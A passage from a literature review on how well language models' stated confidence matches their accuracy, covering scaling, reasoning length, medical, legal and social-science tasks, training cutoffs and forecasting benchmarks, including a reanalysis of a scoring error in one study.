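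Some of the damage to token probabilities may be easy to undo. Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF models looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing the scores used to compute the probabilities by a constant called the temperature largely fixed this. With two options, their temperature of 2.5 lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.86 and one of 0.95 to 0.76. The same temperature worked on three evaluations, which suggests that RLHF had exaggerated the models' confidence by about the same factor on each.

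That is weak evidence against the idea that preference training does more harm on shifted questions. The experiment was quick and used early models, and Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive training might distort probabilities in ways that no single temperature can correct. A direct test would compare a model before and after preference training, on familiar and unfamiliar questions at equal accuracy.

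*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that overconfidence also grew during reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. It reports ECE above 0.3 for every model it tested on problems from two years of a mathematics competition. Some of that error is probably due to the difficulty of the problems.

### Accuracy, ranking and confidence in newer models

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) lets us examine accuracy, ranking and the level of confidence separately. The study asked eleven instruction-tuned models for verbalized confidence on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and on TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. The table below shows the results for the Qwen2.5 family, with ARC-Challenge first and TruthfulQA second in each cell.

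| Parameters | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.7 / 22.4 | 0.497 / 0.631 | 0.522 / 0.477 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5 / 42.9 | 0.210 / 0.412 | 0.492 / 0.495 |
| 3 billion | 75.0 / 59.0 | 0.229 / 0.389 | 0.554 / 0.537 |
| 7 billion | 87.9 / 69.2 | 0.043 / 0.211 | 0.579 / 0.581 |
| 14 billion | 91.8 / 78.5 | 0.023 / 0.129 | 0.655 / 0.629 |

Accuracy rose with every increase in size, while ECE mostly fell. All eleven models had a median stated confidence between 0.80 and 1.00 on both sets. Shen concludes that larger models are better calibrated because their accuracy rises towards a level of confidence that is high and stays fixed. From 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, however, accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose by 8.5 points and ECE didn't fall, so confidence must have risen too.

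Comparing the two sets shows more about the effect of shift. For the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 16.0 points lower on TruthfulQA and ECE was 16.0 points higher. For the largest model, accuracy was 13.3 points lower and ECE was 10.6 points higher. If confidence had fallen as much as accuracy, ECE would have stayed about the same. The largest model did slightly better than the others, but most of its drop in accuracy still led to overconfidence.

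Ranking also improved with size in this family, from chance to an AUROC of about 0.64, which is still weak. The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. Gemma 3 12B answered 89.2% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly, but its AUROC was 0.509, so its confidence was almost useless for finding its mistakes. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) tested four open models and one frontier model on three question sets, including medical entrance exams, and found no systematic effect of model size or domain difficulty on ranking. However, it used the best confidence method for each model and dataset, which could hide differences that would appear with one fixed method.

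Ranking correct answers above incorrect ones may also get harder as models improve. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size had more trouble judging the answers of larger models than those of smaller ones, presumably because larger models make more plausible mistakes. A larger model could therefore be a better judge without having a much higher AUROC on its own answers.

Other comparisons also find smaller gains in calibration than in accuracy. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), larger models were consistently more accurate at grading students' work. Their average ECE for verbalized confidence was 0.142, compared with 0.197 for smaller models, but the gains were mixed for other kinds of confidence. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that calibration improved mildly with size when the wording of questions varied, again with large differences between methods.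 *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that changing the prompting procedure altered models' confidence in the same answer, and that the effect was at least as large in bigger models, including one with 72 billion parameters.

On longer texts, larger models can be only slightly better calibrated. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compared how uncertain base models were while generating text with how badly they predicted human text. The two should match. The gap between them shrank in proportion to scale to the power of −0.10, so reducing it to a tenth would take a ten-billion-fold increase in scale. The improvement was clearer on code.

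Frontier models can lower their confidence on unfamiliar questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models and model settings on 200 private multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a given day. On these, the stronger models gave their answers about 25% confidence, the chance level for four options, but were right more often than that, so they were underconfident. However, a model obviously can't know the kiosk's colour, while its ignorance is not obvious when a question involves a common misconception.

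Within each generation, the larger model had the lower Brier score, but this is weak evidence of better calibration because higher accuracy also lowers the score. A calibrated model that gives every answer the same confidence scores $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is its accuracy, so its score falls from 0.24 at 60% accuracy to 0.09 at 90%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, which would give 0.143 by this formula, but it scored 0.103, so its confidence must also have been higher on average when it was right than when it was wrong. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than older Google models. A calibrated model scores at most 0.25, whatever its accuracy, so low accuracy alone can't explain that result.

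### Does longer reasoning help?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for why this might inflate confidence. Suppose the model settles on an answer at the start and each later step builds on it. Those steps will tend to support the answer, so confidence rises with the length of the chain even though the answer is no more likely to be correct. The argument assumes that the model never changes its answer. If longer reasoning also corrects mistakes, accuracy rises too, and calibration could improve or worsen.

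Some experiments do find that longer reasoning inflates confidence. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that calibration error grew with more reasoning on questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning. Between the low and high settings, ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini but by only 2 for Claude. This analysis leaves out questions that longer reasoning fixes, so it can't show the overall effect. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) found that overconfidence also grew with the reasoning budget in a study of climate-science statements.

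Results on other tasks suggest instead that more reasoning can help. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) used problems with several correct solutions and found that longer reasoning improved accuracy and reduced overconfidence. With short reasoning, confidence stayed high as the problems got harder and the models found fewer of the solutions. For GPT-5, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that the Brier score improved from 0.141 with low reasoning effort to 0.117 with standard effort, but was 0.121 with high effort. Reasoning models were also better calibrated than chat models on the life-expectancy questions of Michael and colleagues, but the two kinds of model differ in much more than the length of their reasoning.

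A correlation between length and confidence can't show how reasoning affects confidence, because models tend to reason for longer on harder questions. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, longer chains went with lower confidence even though reasoning raised confidence on average. The study attributes the rise to the chain converging on an answer before the model gives it. Michael and colleagues noticed the same problem with token probabilities. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, it will give C a high probability as its final answer, so that probability is weak evidence that C is right.

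Token probabilities taken from the chain itself have a different weakness, because they can reflect the chain's length. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) examined a method that discards chains with low token confidence, and found that it works in large part by favoring shorter chains, which are more often correct. If so, the method could discard correct chains on a new kind of question that takes many steps to solve.

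## How reliable is model confidence in medicine, law and science?

On medical exam questions, the best recent models have an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.06. On other specialist tasks, such as scoring the tone of a text for social scientists, ECE can exceed 0.5. The usual explanation for overconfidence in specialist fields is that training data contains little text about them, but specialist questions may also be harder, and experts sometimes disagree about the answers. Exam questions may have leaked into the training data, which would make models look better calibrated on exams than they are in practice.

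### Medical exams

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on 655 questions from licensing exams in five specialties. GPT-4 reworded each question twice without changing the clinical details, for a total of 1,965 questions. For each one, the models chose an answer and divided 100% confidence among the four options. Their confidence averaged 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. The table shows seven of the twelve models, and its last column gives the average confidence in right answers minus the average confidence in wrong ones.

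| Model | Mean confidence (%) | Accuracy (%) | Confidence minus accuracy (points) | Right minus wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.7 | 74.0 | −4.3 | +3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 63.0 | 73.8 | −10.8 | +5.4 |
| GPT-4 | 84.1 | 66.0 | +18.1 | +1.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 57.3 | 63.4 | −6.1 | +5.9 |
| Llama OpenBio (70B) | 77.9 | 59.2 | +18.7 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2-72B | 57.7 | 57.8 | −0.1 | +2.1 |
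| GPT-3.5 | 82.3 | 49.0 | +33.3 | −1.3 |

Only seven of the twelve models had an average confidence clearly above their accuracy, although Omar and colleagues treat overconfidence as the main danger. GPT-3.5 was overconfident by 33 points, while GPT-4o was underconfident by 11. All twelve models had poor discrimination, meaning that their confidence differed little between right and wrong answers. The largest difference was 5.9 points, for Llama-3-70B. Qwen2-72B's average confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly, but its confidence was only 2 points higher when it was right than when it was wrong, so a doctor could not have used it to find the model's mistakes.

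*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 2,000 questions from MedMCQA, a public collection of medical exam questions, with 100 questions from each of 20 specialties. Each model answered a question and then rated its certainty in that answer from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6 | 0.060 |
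| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6 | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6 | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4 | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7 | 0.127 |

Accuracy doesn't explain all of these differences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini got the same share of questions right, but GPT-5-mini's ECE was 50% higher. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but only the fifth best calibrated, because it was overconfident.

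Averaged over the six models, ECE ranged from 0.041 for skin diseases to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Boie and colleagues suggest that dermatology may be better represented in the training data. However, the models were also most accurate on skin diseases and least accurate on social and preventive medicine, and the study did not control for difficulty. Chance also raises ECE in small samples. A perfectly calibrated model that gives every answer 90% confidence would have an expected ECE of about 0.024 on 100 questions, and more if its answers fell into several bins. Much of the error for skin diseases may therefore be noise.

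### Questions without a right option

Unlike an ordinary exam, MetaMedQA, a set of 1,373 medical questions, includes some questions whose options omit the right answer and others that can't be answered at all. Earlier work with MetaMedQA argued that language models lack the metacognition (the ability to judge one's own knowledge) needed for reliable medical reasoning. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, repeated the test with a small OpenAI model and a much stronger one.

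| Measure | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Mean confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| ECE | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| Brier score | 0.318 | 0.112 |
| AUROC | 0.582 | 0.819 |
| Missing answers recognized | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unanswerable questions recognized | 25.9% | 56.2% |

GPT-4.1 nano would have had a better Brier score (0.246) if it had given every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. GPT-5.5 did better than that, and its AUROC shows that a model's stated confidence can separate right from wrong medical answers fairly well. But its average confidence in its wrong answers was high, and it missed about a third of the questions with no right option and 44% of the unanswerable ones. Kadavath and colleagues saw a similar weakness in 2022, when their models chose "none of the above" too rarely. An overall ECE of 0.062 could hide severe overconfidence on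 such questions because it averages them with ordinary ones.

Real patients' records can be incomplete or contradictory, and the review *Large language models in healthcare* warns that exam scores give limited information about how models perform under such conditions. It found that only a minority of medical studies reported calibration. Those that did often found that models were overconfident in their wrong answers, particularly in specialties with little data.

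Asking a model the same question several times reveals only some of its errors. In *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering*, Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models and found that disagreement between a model's answers was a useful warning of arbitrary errors. It did not reveal errors that a model repeats with confidence, which they consider the most worrying in a clinic. They recommend using agreement to decide which answers to check first, but never as proof that an answer is right.

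### Court cases and changes in the law

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, tested four early models on US case law. They sampled 5,000 cases from each level of the federal courts and asked questions such as who wrote the majority opinion and whether the court affirmed the decision below. On questions with a verifiable answer, error rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. All four models were overconfident, and GPT-4, the most accurate, was only the third best calibrated. ECE was 0.057 for PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2.

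The models made more errors and were worse calibrated on cases from lower courts. Among Supreme Court cases, three of the four models made far fewer errors on roughly the most prominent tenth, measured by how central a case is in the citation network. Both results fit the idea that models perform best on the subjects people write about most. But among the appeals courts, the models did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential.

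The comparison between courts doesn't separate the rarity of the cases from the difficulty of the questions. The citation in each question reveals the level of the court, so "Which court decided this case?" has one possible answer for a Supreme Court case, 13 for an appeals case and 94 for a district case. A blind guess would be right about 8% of the time for an appeals case and 1% for a district case. Comparing Supreme Court cases by prominence is fairer because the questions are the same, but that result covers errors, not calibration.

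Rare legal cases can't be assumed absent from the training data either, because developers have trained language models on US case law, which is in the public domain, as Dahl and colleagues point out. When the models they tested lacked an answer, they tended to give a famous one. Llama 2, for example, named Justice Joseph Story as the author of far too many opinions. Dahl and colleagues link this tendency to the high ECE on questions about courts and authors. It resembles the blind guess that Kang and colleagues fine-tuned their models to make, but here the guess seems to depend on how famous the answer is.

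Newer services answer more legal problems correctly, though the problems are not comparable. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three chat services in early 2026 on 60 anonymized contract disputes under Indian law. The services had to reach a verdict and rate their confidence from 1 to 10.

| Service | Right | Wrong | Wrong with confidence of 9 or 10 | Mean confidence |
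|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 53 | 7 | 4 | 9.4 |
| Perplexity | 46 | 14 | 9 | 8.8 |
| Meta AI | 41 | 19 | 19 | 9.1 |

Meta AI reported a confidence of at least 9 every time it was wrong. John and colleagues caution that their count of confident errors is not a formal estimate of calibration. Their prompt told the services to act as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict, which may have raised their confidence.

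Ten of the disputes tested a 2018 amendment that made courts more likely to order a party to carry out a contract. The three services together got 18 of 30 answers right on these disputes and 122 of 150 on the others. John and colleagues suggest that the many judgments from before 2018 outweigh the new rule in the training data, but note that they can't confirm this from outside the models. The evidence for this explanation is thin, because the services also got only 21 of 30 answers right on the ten disputes about damages and contract terms, which rest on established principles.

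Perplexity, which searches the web before it answers, invented a seven-day period for remedying a breach in a dispute where the law requires 30 days' written notice. Another dispute depended on whether the amendment applies to older contracts. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that it does not, but recalled that judgment in 2024. Meta AI answered as if the question were settled and gave a confidence of 10. More text about the amendment would not have justified that confidence, because the law itself was uncertain.

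### Climate statements and proofs

In climate science, researchers have tested whether models can judge how confident the experts are. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) labels many statements in its reports as having low, medium, high or very high confidence. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* hid the labels of 300 statements and asked models to guess them. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 48.7% right, the best result among models without web search, compared with 36.2% for three people who were not climate experts. Most models guessed too high, especially on statements labelled low or medium.

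The study then varied how many tokens Gemini 2.5 Flash could use for reasoning. As the budget rose from 0 to 384 tokens, the model's overestimate of the experts' confidence grew from 6% to 21.3%. On a second task, which used expert ratings of whether substances and other exposures cause cancer, the overestimate grew from 15.6% to 35.6% with 320 tokens. On the climate statements, accuracy rose from 41.7% to a peak of 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget. The study concludes that longer reasoning consistently harms calibration, but results from one model are limited evidence for such a general claim.

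The test also differs from the usual measure of calibration, because an IPCC label describes the evidence for a statement, not the probability that a model's guess is correct. A model could guess many labels wrongly and still be well calibrated if its confidence in its guesses matched how often they were right.

A model can guess some of the labels from the wording alone. When OpenAI's o3 received all 300 statements at once, it eventually wrote a short program that looked for phrases such as "very likely" and "suggest", and this program got 40.7% right. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose to 89.3% with web search. The study presents this as a sign that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. However, the IPCC reports print each label directly after its statement, so the model may have found the answers in its search results.

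Mathematics is a cleaner test of calibration because experts seldom disagree about whether a step in a proof is valid. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) measured calibration on a task in which models fill gaps in proofs. Claude 4.5 Opus had a gap of 0.22 between confidence and accuracy in its worst confidence bin, while Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 had gaps of 0.7 to 0.9 in individual bins. The paper concludes that size and reasoning ability are not enough to make a model calibrated.

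### Labelling texts for social science

Social scientists use language models to turn texts into numbers, for instance by scoring from 0 to 100 how polite a message is. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, compared eight models with human ratings on 14 such scales. They counted a score as correct if it fell within a set distance of the human rating, such as 10 points, and asked each model how likely its score was to be correct.

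The ECE of this verbalized confidence ranged from 0.342 for GPT-5-nano to 0.540 for Ministral-8B. GPT-5-mini's scores had the highest rank correlation with the human ratings (0.605), but its ECE was 0.466. Confidence based on token probabilities, available for the four models that the researchers ran themselves, had a lower ECE of 0.180 to 0.228. The Brier scores for this confidence were still between 0.229 and 0.262, about the same as the 0.25 a model would get by always giving a confidence of 0.5.

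Such errors can distort research results. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5-nano rate about 4,000 sentences from US central bank minutes by whether they favoured tighter or looser monetary policy. They then estimated how strongly this stance was related to changes in consumer prices.

| Ratings used | Estimated slope |
|---|---|
| Human labels | 0.0855 |
| All GPT-5-nano ratings | 0.0477 |
| Only ratings with confidence above 90 | 0.0261 |

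Keeping only the most confident ratings, which was expected to remove errors, reduced the slope from 56% of the human estimate to 31%. Some of this fall may not come from wrong ratings, because filtering also changes which sentences remain. In either case, a researcher who trusted the filter would have reported less than a third of the effect found with human labels.

### Is specialist text too rare?

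Dahl and colleagues compared famous and obscure Supreme Court cases and found good evidence that models make more mistakes on material that people seldom discuss. This doesn't explain why confidence stays high, since models could be less confident about obscure cases. Omar and colleagues' results allow a rough test of whether more specialist training helps. Llama OpenBio, a model specialized in biomedicine, was 4 points less accurate than the general Llama-3-70B but 21 points more confident. If a lack of medical text were the main cause of overconfidence, the specialized model should have done better. But fine-tuning may have raised its confidence, as it did in Chen and colleagues' experiments, so the comparison doesn't rule out a lack of medical text as the main cause.

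This explanation also fits the social-science results poorly. Politeness and emotion are part of everyday language, yet models were much worse calibrated when scoring them than when answering medical exam questions.

The evidence for difficulty is stronger. In Michael and colleagues' life-expectancy test, harder questions on the same subject were enough to make models overconfident. Difficulty could also explain the gap between skin diseases and preventive medicine, but not the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, which were equally accurate on the same exam. None of the medical or legal studies compares common and rare topics at equal accuracy, so they can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of rarity.

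Disagreement among experts limits how accurate any model can be. Suppose each question's official answer comes from one expert, and 70% of experts hold the majority view. A model that always gives the majority view is right 70% of the time, so any confidence above 0.7 is too high. This may be part of the problem with the social-science scales, and Boie and colleagues suggest that ambiguous answers contributed to the errors in preventive medicine. To test this explanation, researchers would need to have several experts answer each question and check whether overconfidence is highest where the experts disagree. The errors on proofs suggest that disagreement is not the whole explanation.

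Leaked exam questions would instead hide overconfidence. Suppose a model has memorized 40% of an exam, gets 75% of the other questions right, and is always 90% confident. Its accuracy on the exam is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 85%, so it is overconfident by 5 points. On new questions, its accuracy is 75% and it is overconfident by 15 points. Omar and colleagues' reworded questions give little protection against this because the clinical details are the same. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) wrote textbooks and exam questions about an imaginary organ, the Glianorex, to separate memorized knowledge from reasoning. Measuring confidence on such questions would show how much of the good calibration on medical exams depends on memory.

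### Comparison with people

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* compared people with several chatbots on factual questions based on unpublished data, so neither group could look up the answers. The people and all the models except Claude Sonnet were overconfident both before and after answering. Claude Sonnet was underconfident before answering and overconfident afterwards. Overconfidence can therefore occur even when the questions have not leaked. All the models except ChatGPT were better calibrated than the people.

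The people did relatively better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. When the study measured this separately for each participant, the people outperformed every model except Gemini, although all the scores were close to chance.

These participants were not specialists, and a fair comparison would need doctors or lawyers to state their confidence on the same questions as the models. Omar and colleagues took their questions from an earlier study in which GPT-4 outperformed doctors in psychiatry and performed similarly to them in surgery and internal medicine. That study compared exam performance, so the doctors may still have been better at judging which of their own answers were likely to be wrong.

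## How confident are models about events after their training cutoff?

A model's training data may include an obscure medical or legal question, but it should not include the outcome of an event after the training cutoff. Some questions about such events ask for facts that other people now know, such as who won an election. The model doesn't know them, so it should decline to answer or give its guess a low confidence. Other questions ask for a forecast made before anyone knew the outcome, when a confidence of 60% may have been the best anyone could offer.

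Many models decline to answer most questions about news from after their training cutoff. When they forecast, they tend to be overconfident, although the worst published figure seems to come from a scoring error.

### Facts settled after the cutoff

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. They chose questions that nobody could have answered reliably before the event, and told the models to reply "I don't know" rather than speculate. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2. An algorithm then looked for dates when a model's average score dropped abruptly.

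Many models had more than one such date. Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024. The model declined to answer 28.7% of the questions before the first drop, 46.8% between the two drops and 95.1% after the second. Anthropic gives the model's cutoff as January 2025, which is close to the second drop but doesn't reflect the first. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that different stages of training used data from different periods. A model with an official cutoff in 2025 may therefore be only partly familiar with events in 2024.

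Models are also poor at identifying their own cutoffs. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gave its cutoff as September 2021. OpenAI lists July 2024, and the model's test scores dropped at September 2023. For the period after that drop, the model still answered about two thirds of the questions, although its average score was only 0.19 out of 2.

Pęzik and colleagues conclude that smaller models decline less often and so are more likely to invent answers about recent events. This is clearly true of Google's Gemma 3, but the difference is much smaller in other families, and in Claude 3 it is slightly reversed. The table gives the share of questions each model declined after its last drop.

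| Family | Smaller model | Declined (%) | Larger model | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4B | 13 | 27B | 46 |
| GPT-OSS | 20B | 28 | 120B | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 81 | 70B | 86 |
| GPT-4o | mini | 96 | full | 99 |
| Claude 3 | Haiku | 97 | Opus | 96 |

The differences between model families are far larger than those within them, so how a developer trains a model to respond probably matters more than its size. These figures don't measure calibration, because the models gave no confidence estimates. A model may also decline often because it was trained to refuse questions about anything after a certain date, even ones it could answer correctly.

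Many questions contain no recent date to signal that the model's knowledge may be out of date. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood required action. The EU had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024, after the model's knowledge appears to end. The model's answer relied on older, less protective US thresholds, with no caveat that they might not be current. This is a concept shift, like the Messi example.

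### A scoring problem in KalshiBench

Confidence in a yes-or-no forecast can mean either the probability that the event will happen or the probability that the forecaster's answer is right. If a model predicts "no" and is 95% sure, the first probability is 5% and the second is 95%, so confusing them can make a good forecast look very bad.

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, introduced KalshiBench, a set of questions from Kalshi, a market for contracts on future events. He tested five models on 300 questions that resolved in October and November 2025, after the training cutoffs he lists for the models. He reports an expected calibration error of 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 and between 0.284 and 0.395 for the other four. GPT-5.2 had the highest error, and his reliability table shows that it was right only 33.7% of the time when its confidence was above 90%.

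That figure appears to be wrong. The accuracies in GPT-5.2's confidence bins, weighted by the number of answers in each, should average to its overall accuracy of 65.3%. They average 40.3%, which is exactly the share of questions whose outcome was "yes" (121 of 300). The table therefore shows how often the event happened instead of how often the model was right. This would be correct if GPT-5.2 had given the probability of "yes", as the prompt asked. But it predicted "yes" only 69 times and gave a number below 50% only once, so it seems to have given its confidence in its own answer, which the scoring treated as the probability of "yes".

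The prompt may have caused the confusion. It called for confidence that the answer was "yes", but then stated that if the model was 70% confident, it should be correct about 70% of the time. When GPT-5.2 predicted "no" with 95% confidence and the event didn't happen, the scoring would have treated this as 95% confidence in "yes" and added 0.95² ≈ 0.90 to its Brier total, instead of the correct penalty of 0.05² = 0.0025.

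This explanation is an inference from the published tables. Nel does not discuss the problem, but his direct count of wrong answers supports the explanation. GPT-5.2 was wrong on 27.7% of the answers it gave with confidence above 90%, so it was right about 72% of the time, not 34%.

The other models seem to have made the same mistake to different degrees. In the table below, a model that followed the prompt should have about as many numbers above 50% as "yes" predictions. The last column is the average confidence in the predicted outcome minus accuracy. Nel reports this average separately, and the mistake should hardly affect it.

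| Model | "Yes" predictions | Numbers above 50% | Reported ECE | Confidence minus accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 123 | 0.120 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96 | 257 | 0.284 | 9.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 81 | 222 | 0.298 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 299 | 0.395 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 72 | 180 | 0.297 | 16.0 |

All five models were still overconfident, and Claude was still the best calibrated by this measure. GPT-5.2's true ECE is at least 0.148, the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy, but the tables don't give enough detail to calculate it exactly.

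Two of Nel's main conclusions are now doubtful. He argues that longer reasoning harms calibration, based mainly on GPT-5.2, which used the most reasoning and had the highest ECE. In the corrected comparison, its ECE is close to those of Qwen3 and Kimi-K2. He also found that only Claude did better than a forecaster who always gives the overall share of "yes" outcomes, but the scoring fault probably made the other models' Brier scores worse.

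### What a Brier score is made of

Studies of forecasting usually report the Brier score, which depends on the questions as well as the forecasts. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split it into three parts. Suppose a forecaster uses a few distinct probabilities $p_k$, each on $n_k$ of $N$ questions. Let $o_k$ be the share of events in group $k$ that happened, and $\bar{o}$ the share that happened overall. Then

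$$\mathrm{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes. It is 0.25 when half of the events happen and falls as outcomes become more one-sided.

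Suppose 40 of 100 events happen, a base rate of 0.4. A model gives 50 of the events a probability of 0.7, and 30 of these happen. It gives the other 50 a probability of 0.1, and 10 of these happen. In each group, the forecast differs from the share of events that happened by 0.1, so reliability is 0.1² = 0.01. Those shares, 0.6 and 0.2, each differ from the base rate by 0.2, so resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. Uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the Brier score is 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.21. A forecaster who always gives the base rate is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, and scores 0.24.

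Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. Nel compares Claude's score of 0.227 with the 0.15 to 0.20 that he says the best human forecasters typically achieve, but some of that difference could arise because the humans' questions were easier or had more one-sided outcomes. The base rate on the same questions is a safer comparison.

### Forecasts on either side of the cutoff

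Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, made this comparison on 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, another prediction market. They gave each model only the question, without search or market prices, and asked for the probability of "yes". Half the questions had resolved by the end of 2024, and the rest resolved on or after 30 June 2025.

| Model | Brier, earlier questions | Brier, later questions | Base rate, later questions |
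|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.211 | 0.183 | 0.216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.196 | 0.186 | 0.216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.220 | 0.189 | 0.217 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.211 | 0.192 | 0.216 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.231 | 0.210 | 0.216 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.264 | 0.234 | 0.216 |

All four Claude models did better than the base rate on the later questions, but only by 0.024 to 0.033. The newer versions did not improve on the older ones, and Opus 4.6 was slightly but significantly worse than Opus 4.1. The larger Qwen model was clearly better than the smaller one.

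The scores improved after the cutoff, even though models could no longer remember outcomes. Li and colleagues split the Brier score for Opus to examine this improvement.

| Part of the Brier score | Earlier questions | Later questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

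The model's resolution, its ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, fell after the cutoff, as one would expect if it had lost some help from memory. Its calibration improved, with the typical gap between forecast and frequency (the square root of reliability) shrinking from about 15 percentage points to 11. This improvement was slightly smaller than the fall in resolution, so the overall score improved only because outcomes on the later questions were more one-sided, which lowered uncertainty by 0.018. The confidence intervals for both reliability and resolution overlap, so the changes may be smaller than they look, but there is no sign that this model's calibration got worse after the cutoff.

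Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, found a much larger effect of the cutoff. He asked 15 models about 208 statements based on questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. For eleven of the models, some of the questions had resolved before the training cutoff. All eleven were more accurate on those questions than on later ones, by 5 to 26 percentage points. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77.8% to 51.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 69.9% to 44.2%.

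Confidence did not clearly fall along with accuracy. Douven measured how far each probability was from 50%, and found significantly less extreme forecasts after the cutoff for only two of the eleven models, both from Google's Gemini family. Confidence in the other nine may have fallen by amounts too small for the test to detect, especially since some had only 27 questions from before their cutoff. But accuracy fell by 26 points without a clear fall in confidence, which suggests that overconfidence grew.

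Douven's results on the most recent questions also point to serious miscalibration. On 94 questions that resolved after every model's cutoff, the average of the 15 models' forecasts scored 0.313, well above the uncertainty of 0.249. Resolution can't be negative, so the reliability term must be at least 0.064, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 25 percentage points between forecasts and observed frequencies. The estimate is rough because the set is small. The average of the ten commercial models scored 0.312, so weaker models don't explain the result. A method that learned from earlier questions how much weight to give each model scored 0.241, barely better than always forecasting the base rate.

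The choice of questions may explain why the two studies disagree. Douven used only questions with at least 75 traders, and the outcomes of popular questions are more likely to appear in training data. Li and colleagues sampled from more than 600,000 markets, many of which probably received little attention. They also grouped their questions by trading volume. All four Claude models did at least as well on the busiest markets as on the quietest before the cutoff, but worse after it. Models that had memorized mainly prominent outcomes would show this pattern.

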